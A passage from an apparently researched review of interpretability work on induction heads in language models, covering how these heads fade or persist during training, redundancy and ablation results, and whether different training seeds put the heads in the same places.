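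The paper offers two conjectures about the change. The first is that a head learns to find and copy tokens, then develops the more useful function-vector mechanism from that ability and stops doing induction. The order of events and the fall in induction scores both fit this conjecture. However, some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training, so a head doesn't have to pass through an induction stage.

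The second conjecture is that these heads perform both functions, and that they still copy but their induction scores fall because they now divide their attention between more kinds of pattern. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because removing function-vector heads without high induction scores lowers few-shot accuracy. If function-vector heads needed induction, removing these ones should have less effect.

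But "without high induction scores" here means only outside the top 2%. In most of the models, function-vector heads rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so the heads in this test may still perform some induction, and the result doesn't rule out the second conjecture.

The most direct test of whether former induction heads still contribute to induction would be to remove them from the finished model and measure the loss on repeated random tokens. A rise in loss would show that they do. To test the first conjecture, Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

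### Two meanings of turnover

"Turnover" can therefore mean either that different heads show the induction pattern or that the model depends on different heads for induction. In Pythia-1B, both kinds occurred. The three fading heads lost the pattern and, as far as the test can detect, their causal role. In OLMoE, L6·H1 lost the pattern but kept a causal role.

How stable the circuit seems depends on whether we count the heads that kept their attention pattern or the heads the model still needs. Two of OLMoE's five early induction heads kept the pattern to the end. If those two also kept working, the model still needs at least three of the five, or four if L7·H15 still contributes.

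Other evidence suggests that the usual induction score misses heads that use earlier text. A commenter on the post *some common confusion about induction heads* describes an experiment on GPT-2 small that replaced the distant context in a head's input with text from an unrelated document. Doing this to some heads with low induction scores made the model's predictions worse. These heads may do something other than induction, but a score based on attention to one position would miss their contribution either way.

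Conversely, a head's attention pattern alone can overstate its role. L5·H7 in Pythia-1B finished with an induction ratio of about 50, but when Xu removed it along with the other two fading heads, there was no measurable effect. The head may attend to B without copying it strongly enough to matter. Xu's screen measures only attention, so it can't distinguish between a head that stopped attending and one that stopped copying.

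### Does the model keep the same algorithm?

A model could replace its heads one at a time while preserving the steps they carry out. Tigges and colleagues tested this on the task of choosing between two names, using prompts like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the finished Pythia-160M, they found three steps:

1. Induction heads detect that "John" is repeated. In larger models, duplicate-token heads also help.
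2. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary", while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

They measured the connections between these steps with path patching, which estimates how much one component affects the answer through another. The method uses a second prompt that differs only in the repeated name: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". To measure how an S-inhibition head affects the name-movers, for example, the researcher:

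1. Runs both prompts and records every head's output.
2. Runs the first prompt again with the S-inhibition head's output taken from the second prompt and all other heads held at their original outputs. The researcher records what the name-movers would now receive and compute.
3. Runs the first prompt once more, changing only the name-movers to match that recording, and measures the change in the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John".

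If the gap shrinks, the S-inhibition head was helping the model through the name-movers. Tigges and colleagues added up the size of these effects for all the S-inhibition heads, then divided by the total for all heads that could affect the name-movers. For example, if S-inhibition heads accounted for 1.4 logits out of a total of 2.0, the score would be 70%. They calculated similar scores for the other two steps.

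The team identified the heads again at each checkpoint, so a score could stay the same even if different heads were responsible. They tested Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using every checkpoint after the circuit formed in the smallest model and about a third of those checkpoints in the larger ones. The scores stayed fairly steady, generally above 50%, and were above 70% for the last step. They did not change suddenly when individual heads changed.

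This is good evidence that the broad structure of one task's circuit lasts, but it doesn't test induction itself. Induction heads take part only in the first step, where they help identify the repeated name rather than predict what follows it. Tigges and colleagues also grouped induction heads with duplicate-token heads and used a lenient test for both, an above-average score on either behavior. If an induction head became a duplicate-token head, as L6·H1 did in OLMoE, the score for this step might not change.

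The scores are also proportions, so each group's share would stay the same if every relevant head became half as influential. A similar study of induction would have to measure the connections from previous-token heads to induction heads, and from induction heads to the output, both in absolute terms and as shares.

### Several heads sharing the work

Redundancy is a simpler explanation for why induction survives. If several heads copy the same token, the model can lose one and still make the right prediction. Singh and colleagues found this redundancy in their two-layer model, where all eight heads in the second layer developed some induction behaviour.

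Removing any one of these heads hardly affected accuracy, except for the strongest, Head 3, whose removal lowered it from nearly 100% to about 98%. Several heads could still do much of the task alone when Singh and colleagues removed all the other second-layer heads, so the small effect of removing a head doesn't mean that it did nothing. Head 3 achieved about 98% by itself, almost the same as the other seven together.

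The heads' contributions can add together even when removing one barely affects accuracy. Suppose three heads add 6, 3 and 2 to the correct label's logit margin over its rival, for a total of 11. Removing the strongest head leaves a margin of 5, so the model still answers correctly despite losing more than half of its margin. Singh and colleagues warn that removing heads one at a time can therefore make useful heads look irrelevant.

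The same thing happened in a larger model. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model on short stories mixed with a retrieval task, in which the model read a code word and had to repeat it later. Four heads in the first layer attended to the code word. At step 4,000, removing one of these heads at a time lowered the retrieval score by between 1 and 25 points, and the four drops added up to 37 points. Removing all four together lowered it by 69 points, from 84% to 15%, so the remaining heads must have compensated when only one was missing.

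These four heads also kept their role for the rest of the tested period. Removing them lowered accuracy from 98% to 40% at step 800, and from 99.5% to 17% at step 10,000. Redundancy evidently doesn't force heads to change roles, though it may make such changes less harmful to accuracy.

Induction heads look less redundant in Xu's results on the single-pair induction test. In the 124-million-parameter GPT-2-style model, which got 16.1% of the sequences right, removing any one of three induction heads lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points. Removing all three along with three previous-token heads lowered it by 15.3 points, no more than the sum of the three individual losses. In the finished OLMoE, removing either the fading heads or the late joiners eliminated more than 80% of the correct answers, so neither group could fully replace the other.

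Part of this contrast probably comes from the difficulty of the tests. When a model nearly always succeeds, it has enough margin to lose a head without making more errors, which can hide that head's contribution. When it succeeds only 5% of the time, the correct token may barely rank first even in its successes. A small drop in that token's probability is then enough to displace it, which can make several heads look indispensable. Measuring the correct token's loss on long repeats would reduce both problems.

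### Self-repair and a stable supply

Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may also help keep behaviour stable. Self-repair is the tendency of the remaining components to change their outputs when one is missing, which partly makes up for the loss without further training. If self-repair happened with induction, a head could fade with little damage, and training would do little to restore it. Tigges and colleagues didn't test this idea and left the mechanism to future work.

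Another possibility is that the previous-token heads, which form the earlier half of the circuit, last longer than the induction heads. Since one previous-token head can serve several induction heads, a replacement induction head would then only have to learn to match and copy.

The induction circuit depends on previous-token heads. In the 1B-class models, Xu removed eight or nine strong previous-token heads, which lowered accuracy on the induction test to zero in Pythia-1B and OLMo 1B, and to 0.3% in OLMoE. In Fittschen and colleagues' 127-million-parameter model, removing two previous-token heads lowered one induction head's score from 0.70 to 0.01.

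It is less certain whether the supply of previous-token heads is stable. Many of the strongest ones are in the first few layers, and no head in the first four layers of Pythia-1B ever became a sink. Xu describes the changes among previous-token heads in the two dense models as marginal, with fewer than ten dropping out. But each finished model has only about a dozen strong previous-token heads, so losing several could still be substantial. OLMoE's previous-token heads changed more.

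### Handover or spare capacity?

Induction could survive the loss of a head in two main ways. Other heads may learn to copy better as the old one fades (a gradual handover), or they may already be able to copy well enough before it fades (spare capacity). Attention scores alone can't distinguish between these, because a head's score doesn't show how well the model would copy without the other heads.

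The best test would start from a checkpoint where the heads that later fade are still strong, such as step 3,000 of Pythia-1B. The experimenter would permanently disable those heads and continue training on the original data, which EleutherAI's tools can reconstruct. Two control runs would start from the same checkpoint, one with no heads disabled and one with randomly chosen heads disabled in the same layers. The experimenter would mainly measure loss on long repeated sequences, right after disabling the heads and as training continued.

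| Measurement | Gradual handover | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Copying immediately after the heads are disabled | Much worse | Almost unchanged |
| Copying by the remaining heads at that checkpoint | Weak | Already strong |
| Effect of further training | Copying recovers as other heads improve | Little left to recover |

Xu's ablations favour a handover, though not decisively. Disabling the fading heads at formation caused a drop of at least 10 points in both Pythia-1B and OLMoE, so the other heads couldn't immediately replace them. In OLMoE, the late joiners' contribution grew from 1.7 points to 4.3. But these figures come from the single-pair test, which may exaggerate how much each head matters, and Xu reports only two checkpoints for each group.

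Even if new heads clearly took over from old ones, we wouldn't know whether the old heads fade because the new ones have replaced them, or the new heads improve because the old ones are fading. To test this, researchers could repeat the training run while holding the old heads' attention in the induction pattern and letting the rest of the model train, as Singh and colleagues did with parts of their small model. If the new heads still became strong, their rise wouldn't depend on the old heads fading.

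The reverse experiment would add working induction heads early and measure whether the existing ones fade sooner. Fittschen and colleagues have shown that something similar is possible. They built an induction circuit by hand in an untrained model. The circuit's heads scored between 0.74 and 0.81 before training, and the model then developed its induction heads in the same places.

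## Would another training run choose the same heads?

In another run, different heads would probably perform induction. Runs that differ only in their random seed form the same kinds of head at about the same time, and often at a similar depth, but the heads' indices differ. The starting weights of a model's layers don't determine which heads will perform induction. Once a working circuit exists, further training tends to keep it in the same heads, at least for a while.

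### Same time, different place

In Trott's 36 Pythia runs, nine at each of four sizes, previous-token heads began to form at about the same stage of training regardless of seed. A single curve fits these runs closely (R² = 0.95), but most of that fit comes from the difference between checkpoints before and after the rise, so the runs could still differ in detail. Induction heads also formed at similar times across seeds in Aoyama and colleagues' small models.

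The positions of the previous-token heads are less regular. In the finished 14M models, the strongest ones tended to be in one of two neighbouring layers, depending on the seed. Across the four sizes, Trott found only some evidence of a peak in the middle layers.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found a similar split in the same nine 14M runs. They looked for heads that attend from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, such as from "lamb" to "marinated" in "marinated lamb". This attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 for every seed, but the leading head was in one layer in about half of the runs and in the next layer in the others. The clarifying word always came directly before the ambiguous one, so a previous-token head would score well on both this test and Trott's, and the result does not independently confirm Trott's.

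Head numbers vary between runs because they are arbitrary labels within a layer. Swapping two heads along with all their weights doesn't change the model's predictions. A layer of twelve heads therefore has about 479 million equivalent orderings, and chance determines which one a run ends up with.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports on three new training runs, each with a new seed, of the two-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied.

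| New run | Previous-token heads | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| First | L0·H1 | L1·H0 |
| Second | L0·H4 | L1·H6 |
| Third | L0·H0, L0·H3 | L1·H1, L1·H3 |

Every run has both halves of the induction circuit, but no head label has the same role in more than one run. The number of heads involved also varies between runs, which the symmetry between heads can't explain.

### How many heads carry the answer?

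*The price of knowing how a network computes* measured how widely a task was spread across the heads in each of ten training runs of Pythia-160M. On the name-choice task, it paired each prompt with a donor, a second prompt that differs only in the repeated name. If the right answer to the first prompt is "Mary", the right answer to the donor is "John". The experimenter runs both prompts, then reruns the first, replacing some heads' outputs at the final word with their outputs from the donor. If the model now gives "John" a higher probability than "Mary", those heads carried the answer.

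A set of heads counts as sufficient if this swap works on more than 90% of 1,000 prompt pairs. The study measured the size of the smallest sufficient set at 56 checkpoints: the last from each run, two earlier checkpoints from each of the nine additional runs, and 28 earlier checkpoints from the original run. It tested all 144 heads one at a time, then searched among the 24 most influential for larger sets of up to twelve heads.

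These are the results at the end of training:

| Run | Name choice: accuracy | Name choice: success of best single head | Name choice: smallest set found | Induction: smallest set found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.0% | 28.9% | 5 | More than 12 |
| Seed 1 | 98.1% | 86.5% | 2 | More than 12 |
| Seed 2 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 1 | More than 12 |
| Seed 3 | 90.6% | 75.4% | 3 | 12 |
| Seed 4 | 98.6% | 27.7% | 3 | More than 12 |
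| Seed 5 | 98.4% | 23.6% | 3 | 12 |
| Seed 6 | 98.9% | 61.4% | 2 | More than 12 |
| Seed 7 | 98.5% | 67.3% | 2 | 12 |
| Seed 8 | 97.9% | 97.8% | 1 | 12 |
| Seed 9 | 96.0% | 88.9% | 2 | More than 12 |

The runs are about equally accurate on name choice but are organised quite differently. One head in seed 2 carries the answer on almost every prompt, while no head in seed 5 does so on even a quarter of them.

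Induction is spread across many more heads in every run. The test sequences contain random words in which a pair A B occurs twice, followed by a final A. The donor sequences have C in place of B. The models prefer the correct answer, B or C, at least 98.9% of the time. The best single head can switch the answer on only 1% to 17% of prompts, depending on the run, and the search found no sufficient set of fewer than twelve heads.

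Such large sets make sense if many heads copy B in parallel. Suppose twenty heads each add 0.5 to the logit of B, which gives B a lead of 10 over C. Swapping one head moves 0.5 from B to C, so the lead falls by only 1. The experimenter would have to swap eleven heads to put C ahead.

The measure depends on how evenly the heads share the work, and some of the swapped heads may only pass on what induction heads supplied, so it isn't a count of induction heads. It also can't show whether the ten runs differ on induction, because the search stopped at twelve heads. A run listed as "more than 12" might need 13 heads or 30, and the search could have missed a smaller set in any run.

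For the Pythia runs, the study reports the sizes of the sets but not which heads were in them. It does name the heads for five models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, trained by one recipe with different seeds. Two heads are enough for name choice in each:

| Seed | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|
| 21 | L8·H4, L10·H10 |
| 49 | L8·H0, L10·H7 |
| 81 | L8·H7, L10·H5 |
| 343 | L8·H6, L10·H0 |
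| 777 | L8·H7, L9·H0 |

The layers are similar across the five models. Every pair includes a head in layer 8, and in four of the models the other head is in layer 10. The head numbers look random. L8·H7 appears twice, but if each model's layer 8 head were drawn at random from the twelve in that layer, there would be a 62% chance of at least one head repeating.

These heads show that a circuit can stay at about the same depth from one training run to another while the labels of its heads change. But they select names, so they don't show where induction heads would form.

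### Why the counts jump

As in Xu's screen, a small change near the threshold can look large. If the best head's success rate falls from 91% of prompts to 89%, the smallest sufficient set grows from one head to at least two. A further fall to 29% may not change the count.

The table shows both effects. Seed 9 needs two heads because its best head falls 1.1 points short of the threshold. Seeds 3 and 4 both need three, although the best head succeeds on 75% of prompts in one and 28% in the other. The best head's success rate is more informative than the count, and it ranges from 24% to 99%, which shows that the runs differ.

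At every sampled checkpoint from step 20,000 onwards, the original run scored at least 94% on name choice, but the success rate of its best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. The smallest set of heads found changed size twelve times between consecutive sampled checkpoints, and seven of those changes were between one head and more than one.

The number of heads the original run needed varied between one and five during training, the same range that the ten runs cover at the last step. Some of the differences between runs may therefore be temporary, and comparing the runs at another checkpoint could rank them differently.

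The smallest sufficient set of heads also changes more often than the leading head, the one with the largest average effect. Across the study's four tasks, there were 161 pairs of consecutive checkpoints at which a run's accuracy was at least 90% and differed by less than two points. The set's members changed in 83 of these pairs and its size in 66, but the leading head changed in only 21.

Small prompt samples add more false changes. When a set's true success rate was at most two points below the threshold, an estimate from 100 prompts wrongly accepted a set of that size 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, this still happened 15% of the time.

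### When does a run settle on its heads?

Head labels such as L5·H8 can be compared between runs that start from the same layer weights, because each label then refers to a head with the same initial weights. Fittschen and colleagues trained a 144-head model three times in this way, changing only the embeddings, data order and tokenizer. They repeated the experiment with layers from models they had already trained on other material.

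One of those models had learned from sequences of brackets, in which every opening bracket must eventually close. Another had learned from English text with each word replaced by its part of speech, and a third from ordinary English. After further training on English, Fittschen and colleagues compared the heads in the three runs from each starting point:

| Source of the layers | Induction heads in any run | Induction heads in all three runs | Average overlap of induction heads | Average overlap of previous-token heads |
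|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 12 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Brackets | 19 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Parts of speech | 5 | 4 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| English | 4 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.44 |

The overlaps are Jaccard overlaps, averaged over pairs of runs. Heads counted as induction heads if their prefix-matching score exceeded 0.3.

The lack of overlap from random weights is consistent with the layers' starting weights having no influence. If four of the 144 heads were chosen at random in each run, there would be a 71% chance of no overlap, so three runs are too few to rule out a weak influence.

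Comparing the heads' scores is more informative here than comparing the sets of heads. Across all 144 heads, the correlation between two runs' induction scores was 0.01 when the runs started from random weights and 0.97 when they started from the English-trained layers.

The bracket model is a useful control because it had learned something without forming any induction heads. In the three runs that started from it, the induction heads were as widely scattered as in the runs from random weights, so earlier training alone doesn't fix their location. The bracket model did have one previous-token head, L1·H11, which survived in all three runs. The later heads that became induction heads still differed between runs, so an established previous-token head doesn't determine which heads will use it.

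The results suggest that a run's induction heads are determined as the circuit forms, and that further training reuses them. The reuse is impressive because the new embeddings and tokenizer changed how the model represents every token. However, the further training covered only about 140 million tokens. Xu saw heads lose the induction pattern over hundreds of billions of tokens or more, so induction could still move to other heads later.

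Starting weights may still give some heads an advantage, as Singh and colleagues found in their small network. When they compared 40 heads across five random initialisations, the heads that learned faster when trained alone again tended to become stronger induction heads, although the relationship was weaker than for their other measures. In a language model, the embeddings and the order of the data may override such an advantage.

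The PolyPythias suite includes additional 160M runs that should help separate the effects of starting weights and data order. One group was supposed to change only the starting weights, and another only the data order. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) checked the released models and found that the first group has the same starting weights and data order as the original Pythia-160M. A researcher who relied on the description would wrongly attribute any differences between these runs and the original to the starting weights.

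By the last step, the mislabelled runs' weights were about as far from the original model's as those of the runs with a different data order. A nominal repeat of a training run can therefore end up with weights far from the first run's, although this distance doesn't show whether different heads perform induction.

Runs also diverge in their predictions around the time induction heads form. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of five runs at each of five Pythia sizes. The runs became more alike up to step 256, as they learned how common each token is. They diverged sharply between steps 256 and 2,000 as they began to use context, then slowly became more alike again. The larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest hardly reconverged.

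Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may stabilise training, because the reconvergence begins as in-context learning improves. The learning-rate warm-up ends at about the same step, so the timing alone can't support that explanation. Their result shows that models' predictions can grow more similar, but it gives no evidence that the models are using the same heads.

### Which heads have a counterpart in another run?

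A fair comparison between independent runs has to ignore head numbers. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) instead matched heads by where they attend. They recorded each head's attention on 100 prompts, compared it with that of every head in the same layer of another run, and kept the highest similarity. A head's stability is the average of these highest similarities across all the other runs. They trained 26 kinds of model with two to twelve layers, repeating the smaller ones 50 times each and the twelve-layer ones five times each.

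Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches in any layer, most heads still matched a head at a similar depth, but matches for middle-layer heads spread further into neighbouring layers.

Part of the dip may reflect specialisation, so middle-layer heads don't necessarily do less predictable jobs. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the early and late layers resemble one another more than those in the middle do. A head that is similar to most of its neighbours will have a good match in any run, but a specialised head will have one only if the other run produced its particular counterpart.

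Switching from the Adam optimiser to AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the main update, clearly made heads more stable in the eight-layer and twelve-layer models and in all the attention-only ones. It barely changed their predictive performance. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, so weight decay may help by limiting how large the weights grow.

These figures describe heads in general, so we can't use them to judge how stable induction heads are. An induction head shows its characteristic pattern only when the text repeats. On other prompts, this method would match it by whatever else it attends to. Weight decay might make induction heads easier to match between runs without making them form in the same place.

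### What carries over to another run

A head label applies to only one training run, and because of turnover it should also specify a checkpoint. Removing L8·H6 from another seed of Pythia-410M would remove an arbitrary head from that layer. The standard and deduplicated versions of a Pythia model are also separate runs, so head labels don't carry over between them even though the models share a name.

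It is much safer to generalise about when induction heads form than about which heads they will be, at least between runs with the same architecture, data and training settings. The heads also seem to form at roughly the same depth. A researcher looking for them in a new run could start with the layers where they formed in an earlier one, but would still have to test every head there.

It is less certain whether turnover rates generalise. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, the size of the smallest set changed at least once in all ten runs without much change in accuracy, so this instability isn't peculiar to the original Pythia-160M. But nine of those runs have only three sampled checkpoints each, too few to estimate a rate. For induction heads, Xu's persistence figures come from one run per model.
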